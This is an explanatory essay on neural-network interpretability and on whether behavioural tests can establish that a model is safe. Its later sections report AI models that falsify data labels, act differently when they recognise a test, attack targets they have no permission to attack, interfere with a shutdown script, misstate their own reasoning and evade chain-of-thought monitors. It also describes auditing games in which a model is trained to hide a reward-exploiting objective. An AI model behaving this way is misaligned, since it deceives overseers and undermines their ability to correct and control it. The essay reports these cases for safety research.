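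### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that some of them used a different algorithm. It called Nanda's version the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

A Pizza network starts by placing numbers on a circle, as before, but then averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour dial, 11 and 3 average to a point at 30 degrees, as do 0 and 2. The average of 9 and 5 is at 210 degrees, which is on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 falls on that line, and each other sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the average is on. It can do this with absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. A Clock network needs to multiply its inputs together, which it does using attention, the part of a transformer that moves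 information between tokens.

The Pizza method has trouble with pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 10 and 4 average to the exact centre, and so do 11 and 5, although their sums are different. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that come close are hard to tell apart. Zhong and colleagues looked for this weakness by taking networks with perfect accuracy and cutting them down to fewer circles. With one circle, the Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time, and its mistakes depended on how far apart the two numbers were. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while a Clock network with three was still perfect. The Pizza formula also accounted for about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's output scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

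Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) now dispute that these are two algorithms. For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they downloaded Zhong's trained networks and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. A Clock network should put its sums on the rim of a circle, but in both networks the totals that reached the neurons formed a filled disc, which is what adding two points produces. They conclude that the two networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock doesn't arise naturally. If they are right, Nanda's account needs correcting at the step where the network combines the two angles. The ablations couldn't have settled this because they replaced the neurons' outputs, and the disc appears in the inputs.

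*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and treats all these networks as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical way to recover a number from its remainders. Two networks can therefore share an algorithm when described abstractly but differ when described in more detail.

A less contested example of identical behaviour with different internals comes from a single network. Nanda's network answered its training pairs from memory after 1,400 passes and, just as accurately, by trigonometry after 14,000. A test that used only those pairs couldn't have distinguished the two methods.

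### Testing a claim about a model's insides

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two senses in which an explanation can be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The memorised and trigonometric answers show why the difference matters.

To test the intermediate steps, a researcher has to interfere with them. Suppose she thinks that a particular group of activations in the addition network holds the sum. She runs the network on 20 + 30 and records those activations. Then she runs it on 5 + 7 and overwrites the same activations with the recorded ones. If she is right, the network should answer 50. Any other answer, even a garbled one, is evidence against her hypothesis, because she predicted a specific change and not just damage. A probe can't provide this evidence. Ayonrinde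 and Jaburi, drawing on the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, say that activations represent something only if the model uses the information and an intervention can make it mistake one value for another.

A researcher should also check that the edit doesn't change unrelated behaviour. If replacing "spider" with "ant" had also made Claude misstate the capital of France, we would learn little from the wrong number of legs. In Nanda's experiments, removing the other frequencies served as this kind of control, and it did no harm.

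Even a successful swap can mislead, because the intervention may activate a dormant pathway and produce the predicted output through connections the model doesn't normally use. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) recount a dispute about this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Defenders of the disputed method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the model, which is a reasonable defence if the goal is prediction and control.

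Some popular explanations turned out not to depend on what the model had learned. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision, and for years researchers judged them largely by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image models with random numbers, one layer after another, until no learned weights remained. Maps from two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, barely changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Maps from two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, did change.

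The team also trained models on shuffled labels. If a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same explanations as one trained on the real diagnoses, those explanations couldn't be showing how scans relate to diagnoses. These checks can disqualify a method, but a method that passes may still describe the model badly, because passing shows only that the explanation depends on the model somehow.

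Méloux and colleagues raise a more awkward problem: many incompatible explanations can pass a demanding test. They studied XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. (The six-weight network computes XOR if it receives only 0s and 1s.) XOR can be built as "the first but not the second, or the second but not the first", or as "at least one, but not both". Which of these does a trained network use?

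They trained a network with two middle layers of three neurons each, small enough to search all its subnetworks. They found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each subnetwork could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, all consistent with its activations. They also used swaps like the one above to look for two candidate algorithms in the network, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In all, a network with 18 connections had more than 45,000 explanations, most incompatible with one another. In networks with five neurons in each middle layer, the median number of readings was 910,000.

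This doesn't make interpretability hopeless. XOR has only four possible inputs, too few to rule out many bad explanations, and a language model's far richer behaviour could rule out more. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. But it didn't fall to one, and a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 workable subnetworks in its last few layers alone. As Méloux and colleagues say, anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

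How much this matters depends on the use. An engineer who wants to correct one behaviour can use any explanation that reliably predicts what her edits will do, which is close to the standard of actionability proposed in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026). It matters more to someone who wants to predict what a model will do in untested situations, because two explanations that agree on every test so far may differ on the next. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always settle the choice, since simplicity didn't single out one explanation in Méloux's experiments. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, borrows further criteria from the philosophy of science, such as whether an explanation unifies separate findings, and argues that current methods often neglect them.

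### An account too long to hold

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, think that understanding, at least as people have known it so far, requires a compact description. If researchers produced the one correct account of a language model and it ran to a million pages, they still wouldn't understand the model by this standard. A complete list of the model's weights is already a correct account, but nobody can understand the model by reading it.

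Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. No such short set of rules is known for Go. However many rules a Go player learns, there are others that would still improve her play, and centuries of instructional books haven't captured them all. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that a network with broad human-like abilities is more like Go, because so much of what it has to know is arbitrary. For example, nobody could derive from a principle that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns often hold them.

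They recommend studying the training procedure instead, which fits in a few pages of code. Lipton calls this algorithmic transparency, and it is harder to achieve than they suggest. The addition network also has a short training procedure, but researchers were still explaining why training settles on particular frequencies in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). And a hospital that wants to know why its model misreads certain scans won't find the answer in the training procedure alone, because the same procedure with other data could have produced a model that reads them correctly.

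Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that understanding involves compression, but compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. They disagree with Lillicrap and Kording about what needs compressing. An explanation is always for someone who starts with certain concepts and has a use for it, and that use determines how much detail it needs. For example, the formula for the output scores in Nanda's account misses 5% of their variation, yet replacing the real scores with the formula lowered the loss, so the missing detail was mostly noise. A fully precise account of everything a model does may be the wrong thing to ask for.

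A model might still rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which no human could grasp however good the explanation. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" holds that, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory, people could understand everything important to such a model's behaviour. In a weaker version, they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer this as a conjecture and don't argue for it, but they say that if even the weaker version is false, people working on mechanistic interpretability should consider doing something else.

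Their reply to Lillicrap and Kording works best for questions about a particular behaviour. It works less well for ruling out dangerous behaviour anywhere in a model, because a short account leaves out rare cases first, and those may be the dangerous ones. A longer account could still be understandable. No single engineer can hold the design of an airliner in mind, but a team can understand it because the parts connect in limited, documented ways and each person can master one of them. Lillicrap and Kording mention that strong modularity might make brains easier to understand than artificial networks. It isn't clear how modular large language models are.

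## Finding out what a model has learned

Even without an account of a whole model, people can ask something narrower, such as which of two rules it follows. A good test score might seem to answer that question, but there is a simple argument that it doesn't:

1. Training changes a model's weights to make its outputs on the training examples more accurate.
2. Many different rules give nearly the same outputs on those examples, and on test examples from the same source.
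3. Some of these rules give very different outputs in other situations.
4. Therefore, a good test score doesn't reveal which rule the model has learned, or what it will do in other situations.

Nanda's addition network is a small example of premise 2, because it answered the same sums first from memory and later by using trigonometry. Training favours some rules over others that fit equally well. For example, it can favour rules that need only small weights. But the favoured rule is not guaranteed to be the one the developers wanted.

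### Equal scores, different rules

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on the usual test. One of their simplest examples is an epidemic model with two unknown numbers. The first, β, is how many people an infected person infects per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible. The second, D, is the average number of days that person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so one can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately.

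Suppose the growth rate is 0.2 per day. Two pairs of values fit it equally well: β = 0.3 with D = 10 (0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2), and β = 0.7 with D = 2 (0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2). With the first pair, each infected person initially infects 3 others, and about 30% of the population is infected at once at the peak. With the second, each initially infects 1.4 others, and the peak is below 5%. Both versions would pass any test that used only the early data, but a government that relied on the wrong one would prepare far too many hospital beds or far too few.

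Neural networks have many more numbers that can be wrong. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image models that were identical except for the random seed, which determines, among other things, a network's starting weights. On ordinary photographs, the models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A model's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

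They also trained 100 versions of a language model called BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. All the versions' scores matched human judgments well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. In some versions, these ratings followed the real share of women in each profession fairly closely, with a correlation of about 0.7, while in others the correlation was about 0.3. An employer who picked the version with the best test score would have had little idea how much it relied on gender.

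D'Amour and colleagues found all of these differences with behavioural tests, and they recommend running more of them. Underspecification is therefore mainly a reason to test models better, though it is also a reason to look inside a model when nobody knows what to test for.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the project's datasets covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and recorded 46 things about each, such as age, heart rate and X-ray findings.

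In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset the networks' AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors to get a score. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor, so guessing would give 0.5. The team still decided not to use the neural networks on patients, because of something a different model had learned.

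That model consisted of rules that a person could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but they told the team that the rule probably described a real pattern, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk about the project. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

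The data recorded how patients fared after treatment, but the hospitals wanted to know who needed treatment. A model that followed the asthma rule might have advised sending asthmatics home without the care that had made them look low-risk.

Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a pattern like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the situation that matters. D'Amour and colleagues mention another shortcut, in a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. A new patient whom no doctor had examined would not have those marks.

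The team was certain that the pneumonia networks had learned that asthma lowers risk, because the rule-based model had learned it. This was a sensible guess, since the pattern was real and the networks were better at finding patterns, but nobody had looked inside the networks to check. The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but gave up on the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, and a network could then have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma rule, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

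D'Amour and colleagues don't count this as underspecification, because training again with a different seed wouldn't have helped. Asthmatics in the data did die less often, so any model that predicted the data well would tend to learn the rule. Comparing models trained in the same way can reveal underspecification, because disagreement between them is a sign that training doesn't determine a single rule. That comparison could have missed the problem in the pneumonia case, since all the models might have learned the same dangerous rule.

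Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the larger dataset with a new kind of readable model. For each patient, it adds up separate scores for each feature and for a few pairs of features. A doctor can inspect each score as a graph and redraw it if it looks wrong. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model lost little or no accuracy compared with them. Its graphs showed the asthma rule again, along with two patterns the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, probably for the same reason.

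The team's caution was partly justified, since these later discoveries showed that there were other bad patterns for the networks to learn. But the story supports studying the insides of neural networks less strongly than people sometimes suggest. It shows that a readable model can reveal problems in the data, which is a good reason to use one when it is accurate enough, but such a model can't show what a particular network has learned from the same data. In a 2017 talk, Caruana asked which other bad patterns a network might contain that the rule-based model had missed. The approach isn't available for language models, because nobody has a readable model that does the same job.

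A behavioural test could also have checked the networks for the asthma rule. Someone could have changed the asthma entry in a patient's record from "no" to "yes" and seen whether the predicted risk fell. With 46 features, testing each one would have been practical, although 1,035 pairs of features might also interact. A language model's inputs don't come as a short list of features, so a tester has to think of what to change. People reading the rules could find the asthma rule without suspecting it in advance.

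### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The asthma rule was no use to doctors, who already knew why it held. A model might also learn something correct that people don't know, and chess is a good place to look for examples. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any human player. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead.

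Before researchers searched AlphaZero for new chess ideas, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether it had learned familiar ones. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, they trained probes to predict human chess concepts from its activations. These ranged from simple facts, such as whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), to judgements about mobility and overall advantage. Conventional chess programs contained code to calculate many of these concepts, so the team could label large numbers of positions automatically. They ran the probes on every part of the network and on many saved versions from throughout training.

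Researchers could predict many chess concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's activations than from the raw board position, which suggests that the network was computing them. Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluation of a position mostly tracked which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important later. AlphaZero developed in much the same way in a second training run, but its progress didn't simply repeat the history of human chess.

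Like other probing results, these don't show that AlphaZero used the concepts, and what it had learned only partly matched human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch in another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may rely on concepts that people lack, or may store familiar ones in a form that is harder for probes to detect.

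Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that nobody had labelled. They took a chess position and compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with a worse line from its search. Then they looked for a direction in the activations that was consistently stronger along the chosen line, because such a direction might represent the reason for the choice. They favoured directions that involved few neurons, and found them with convex optimisation, which can't get stuck on a solution that is only better than those near it.

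Most directions found this way are useless to a chess player, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether the weaker version chose the same moves as the stronger one in new positions of that kind. They tested whether a concept was new by checking whether it was easier to reconstruct from activations recorded during AlphaZero's games than from those recorded during human games.

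Four top grandmasters then took a test in three stages. They first tried puzzles built around the concepts, then studied similar puzzles along with AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new ones. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%.

Teaching players at this level something new about chess in a short session is impressive, but the numbers are small. Each player solved only about a dozen puzzles at each stage, and the last player's gain was roughly one puzzle. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so players could have improved by picking up AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular concepts. To tell these apart, the study would have needed some grandmasters to practise on AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the concepts.

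Even so, most interpretability research doesn't attempt a test this demanding. Orgad and colleagues, who want the field to prove its practical value, list this study among a few that both proposed a specific use for a finding and showed that it worked.

### A clue about Alzheimer's disease

Anyone can check a new chess idea by playing it out, but checking a new idea in biology may take years. Prima Mente, a company that studies brain disease, trained a model called Pleiades on DNA sequences and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente collected fragments from 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's, and used Pleiades to build a classifier to detect the disease. The classifier worked well, but the company didn't know which signals in the blood it relied on.

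In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* that probes showed Pleiades represented both the methylation and the length of each fragment. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, and estimated how much each one contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This surprised the team, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation but not to fragment length.

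To test the idea, Goodfire built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths. It kept 11 reliably informative measurements out of 2,478. On 25 people from a separate study, the classifier had an AUC of 0.78. A similar classifier based on methylation scored 0.55, and one based on which types of cell the fragments came from scored 0.54, both barely better than guessing. A classifier that combined all three kinds of measurement scored 0.84. On people with Parkinson's disease it scored 0.51, so the signal doesn't seem to come from brain disease in general.

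With only 25 people, these scores are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, overlap a good deal. Goodfire, which sells interpretability services, says that fragment length generalised better to the second group. That may well be right, but the evidence for it is weak.

Even a reliable signal could have a cause unrelated to the disease. For example, clinics might have stored patients' blood for longer than healthy volunteers' blood, which could have changed the mix of fragment lengths. The result from the separate study makes this kind of explanation less likely, but storage times could have differed there too. Goodfire acknowledges the problem and describes its contribution as helping scientists decide which hypotheses to test first. This is useful when there are thousands of candidates and each experiment is expensive.

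### Claude's account of its own arithmetic

Unlike Pleiades, a language model can answer questions about how it works, but its answers need checking. Anthropic showed why in 2025, when it published circuit studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the previous year.

Researchers asked Claude to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 after doing two calculations in parallel. One gave an approximate total, near 92. The other gave the last digit, 5, because numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers saw a different one in the activations.

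The researchers had good evidence for at least part of their account. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in text that did not obviously involve addition, including a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

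Claude need not have been lying about its method. It learned to add through whatever changes to its weights reduced its errors, but it learned to explain addition largely from text written by people, who usually describe carrying the 1. Training didn't require the explanation to match the calculation. As Anthropic points out, people have similar limits, and even a neuroscientist can't describe everything her own brain is doing.

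A model's account of its own reasoning is sometimes right. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as one step in a longer problem, its written reasoning matched its internal computation, which included finding the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one and seems to have guessed. A self-report is therefore a useful hypothesis about what a model did, but weak evidence on its own, because a model can learn to write convincing explanations without learning to write true ones.

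The researchers also traced one reason why Claude 3.5 Haiku makes things up. When someone asks it a question, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Claude answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it can't find a record of Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the default, even though Claude didn't know the answer. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

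This is a shortcut much like the asthma rule. A model that recognises a name usually knows something about the person, so it can do well in training by treating the two as the same. But activating the features for unfamiliar names didn't make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and many of the edits had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. The researchers took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

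### Sullivan's objection

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that link uncertainty, more than opacity, keeps scientists from learning from a model. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. A neural network that recognises skin cancer can help people understand the disease even if nobody knows how the network works, because doctors have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer. Without such evidence, a scientist could follow every step of a model and still not know whether the world works the same way.

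The pneumonia case partly supports her. The asthma rule was very easy to read, yet it would have misled anyone who didn't know how hospitals treated asthmatics. Caruana (2022) said in a later talk that a model containing this rule is good for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare under the usual care, and asthmatics do fare well. Nobody could learn this difference by studying the model more closely. But the team asked the doctors about asthma only because they could read the rule.

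Similarly, the final classifier in the Alzheimer's study has only 11 inputs and is easy to follow, but its creators still don't know whether fragment length reflects the disease. Jensen (2026) explains in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that, on Sullivan's view, such a model offers only a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how things might work. Looking inside Pleiades produced that account, but only laboratory work can show whether it is true. That work would have been hard to start without knowing what to look for among Pleiades's 7 billion weights.

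Sullivan has since written that what matters is the abstract, high-level features a model relies on, rather than the inner details of how it works. Goodfire was trying to find those features. Her argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks scientists must follow a model's whole computation before they can learn from it, but it isn't much of an objection to the kind of interpretability Goodfire practises. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) also argues that when mistakes would do more harm, people should demand both more transparency about a model's inferences and better evidence from outside the model.

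Chess is harder for Sullivan to explain. AlphaZero plays by the same rules as people, and its results leave little doubt that its ideas work, so there is hardly any link uncertainty. Yet top players hadn't picked up these concepts from its published games, apparently because AlphaZero is opaque. Sullivan could reply that the grandmasters learned from positions and moves, as players have always learned from stronger opponents, and that the researchers used AlphaZero's activations only to choose which positions to show them. Her reply would be convincing if other grandmasters learned just as much from AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen without looking inside it, but nobody seems to have tried this.

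The objection is weakest when people want to understand the model itself. Someone who wants to know how Claude adds, or whether a model has a hidden objective that researchers planted for an audit, can look for evidence in the model's internals without having to link the model to something else.

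## Whether tests of behaviour are enough to judge a model safe

A company about to release a model wants to know how it will behave with millions of strangers, and most of its evidence comes from behavioural tests. The case for also looking inside the model goes like this:

1. Behavioural tests cover only a small share of the inputs a model will meet in use.
2. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test.
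3. A model's internals carry information about what it will do that its outputs don't.
4. People can read that information reliably enough to act on it.
5. Therefore, people who judge whether a model is safe should use internal evidence as well as behavioural tests.

The weaknesses of behavioural tests are fairly easy to establish. Most of the disagreement is over whether anybody can read a model's internals well enough to make up for those weaknesses.

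### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and the model passes them all. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10,000. This is about 37% for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and about 5% for a rate of 3 in 10,000. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, this limit is 3 divided by the number of tests, provided the model passes them all.

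Whether that is good enough depends on how much people use the model and how harmful a failure is. At 100 million uses a day (an illustrative figure), 3 failures in 10,000 would come to 30,000 a day. That might be tolerable if the failures were rude answers, but not if they were help with a weapon. To support a claim of less than one failure a day, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

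A small test can easily miss rare behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so 100 runs were enough to reveal the behaviour in that model. At Astra's rate, there would have been an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels in 100 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which supports a rate below 1.5 in 10,000 for prompts like that one.

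Judging a model safe from tests of its behaviour assumes that the test inputs resemble those it will meet in use. Models that behave alike on one kind of input can differ on another. Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying real use, as OpenAI did with 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding tool. But people who want a model to misbehave choose their inputs for that purpose. Amodei points out that developers can discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, only by trying prompts until one works. He hopes that looking inside models will let developers block jailbreaks systematically.

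Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need more than a model's outputs. They say that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a model without further assumptions. They want auditors to have the weights and activations, along with "outside-the-box" information such as the training data and the developer's own test results. Auditors could work through a controlled interface or at the developer's offices to limit the risk of leaks, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

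Much of what Casper and colleagues want to do with this access doesn't require understanding the model. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful output, instead of guessing. She can also retrain the model briefly to see whether a capability its developer suppressed comes back. These are good reasons to give auditors the weights, but they don't show that interpretability works.

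Casper and colleagues' best example of why interpretability matters is a model that might change its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor can search its outputs for examples of this, but can't show that there are none. If a classifier couldn't tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't do this, because a model can't act on a difference that it doesn't represent.

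The reasoning is sound, but it will rarely rule out pandering in a capable model. Such a model will nearly always represent the information it would need to pander, because that information is so relevant to the conversation. Finding it with a classifier therefore shows only that the model could pander. If the classifier doesn't find it, the model may still represent it in a form the classifier can't detect. The auditor also has to train the classifier on a finite set of conversations. Activations exist only while a model processes an input, so anyone who studies them can examine only a sample of inputs, as in behavioural tests. An analysis of the weights alone might cover every input, but nobody has a complete one for a large language model.

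*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends testing a model from the outside as the minimum for any audit, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. A recorded output is what the model did, whereas an account of the model's internals can be wrong about what it does. This advantage holds as long as the model behaves the same way in an audit as in any other use.

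### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. It can make the results of behavioural tests misleading, just as a visible speed camera can distort a survey of how fast people drive. Passing ten thousand tests is evidence of a low failure rate in use only if the model would have behaved the same way when it wasn't being tested.

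Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning expressed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort, and in 50.6% at the maximum. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the first of these settings. If a developer threw out 41.1% of 10,000 clean tests for this reason, 5,890 would remain, and the limit on the failure rate would rise from about 3 to about 5 in 10,000. A developer could accept that increase, but a model may also recognise a test without writing so. If Astra had recognised the other 5,890 as well, the results might be no evidence of how it behaves in use. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

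A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. On the replayed coding tasks where neither Astra nor Sol expressed any awareness of being tested, OpenAI found that Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated security exercises, the UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra attack targets it had no permission to attack. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and the institute couldn't tell whether Astra would have attacked real targets too.

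These measurements all rely on what the model writes. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's broader habit of reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task. It warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in the chain of thought.

### Reading the chain of thought

Reading a model's chain of thought may be the strongest behavioural alternative to interpretability. A developer who can read "this looks like a test" doesn't need a probe to detect the same thing. There is reason to expect the text to be informative, because on tasks near the limit of its ability, a model probably has to write down intermediate steps to use them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final answers.

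In 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin about a model that had interfered with a script meant to shut it down. This looked like an instinct for self-preservation. Nanda's team read its chain of thought and found that the model seemed confused. It had been told to solve some maths problems, and a shutdown would have stopped it from finishing. When the team told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the problems, it stopped resisting. The team ended the project there, without needing its more elaborate tools.

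*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model must be unable to do complex tasks without writing out its reasoning. The text must be in readable language and must reflect what the model computes. The monitor, usually another model, must detect harmful behaviour described in the text, and it must perform better with the text than with the model's actions alone.

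The three leading American developers have all reported problems monitoring their newest models. OpenAI found a substantial decrease in how much Astra's chain of thought reveals. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than the company's past models, although Argon's reasoning remained legible. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three publishes measurements for all five conditions, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare them.

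The main problem with Astra is that it writes less. OpenAI reports that its chains of thought are shorter than Sol's and more often empty, and that it can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Most of the gap between the two models closes when OpenAI compares long chains of the same length. In a few kinds of test, however, Astra still writes as if it had reached its answer independently when something else influenced it.

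Astra also has more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow rules about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The more easily a model can control its written reasoning, the weaker that reasoning is as evidence of what the model computed. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

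This trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that developers can train models to write more informative chains of thought, including models whose chains had become less informative. Nobody yet knows how well the gains survive further training. The paper also notes that reading a chain can't help any monitor, however good, if the chain contains nothing relevant beyond what was already in the prompt. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond the chain of thought, and one option it is investigating is to monitor activations. If models keep writing less, more of the information that developers want will be available only in the activations, which developers will need to be able to interpret.

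### Games with planted faults

The clearest evidence about whether people can read a model's internals comes from experiments in which somebody already knows the answer. In an auditing game, one group plants a fault in a model and another group tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Marks's group gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing the objective found it.

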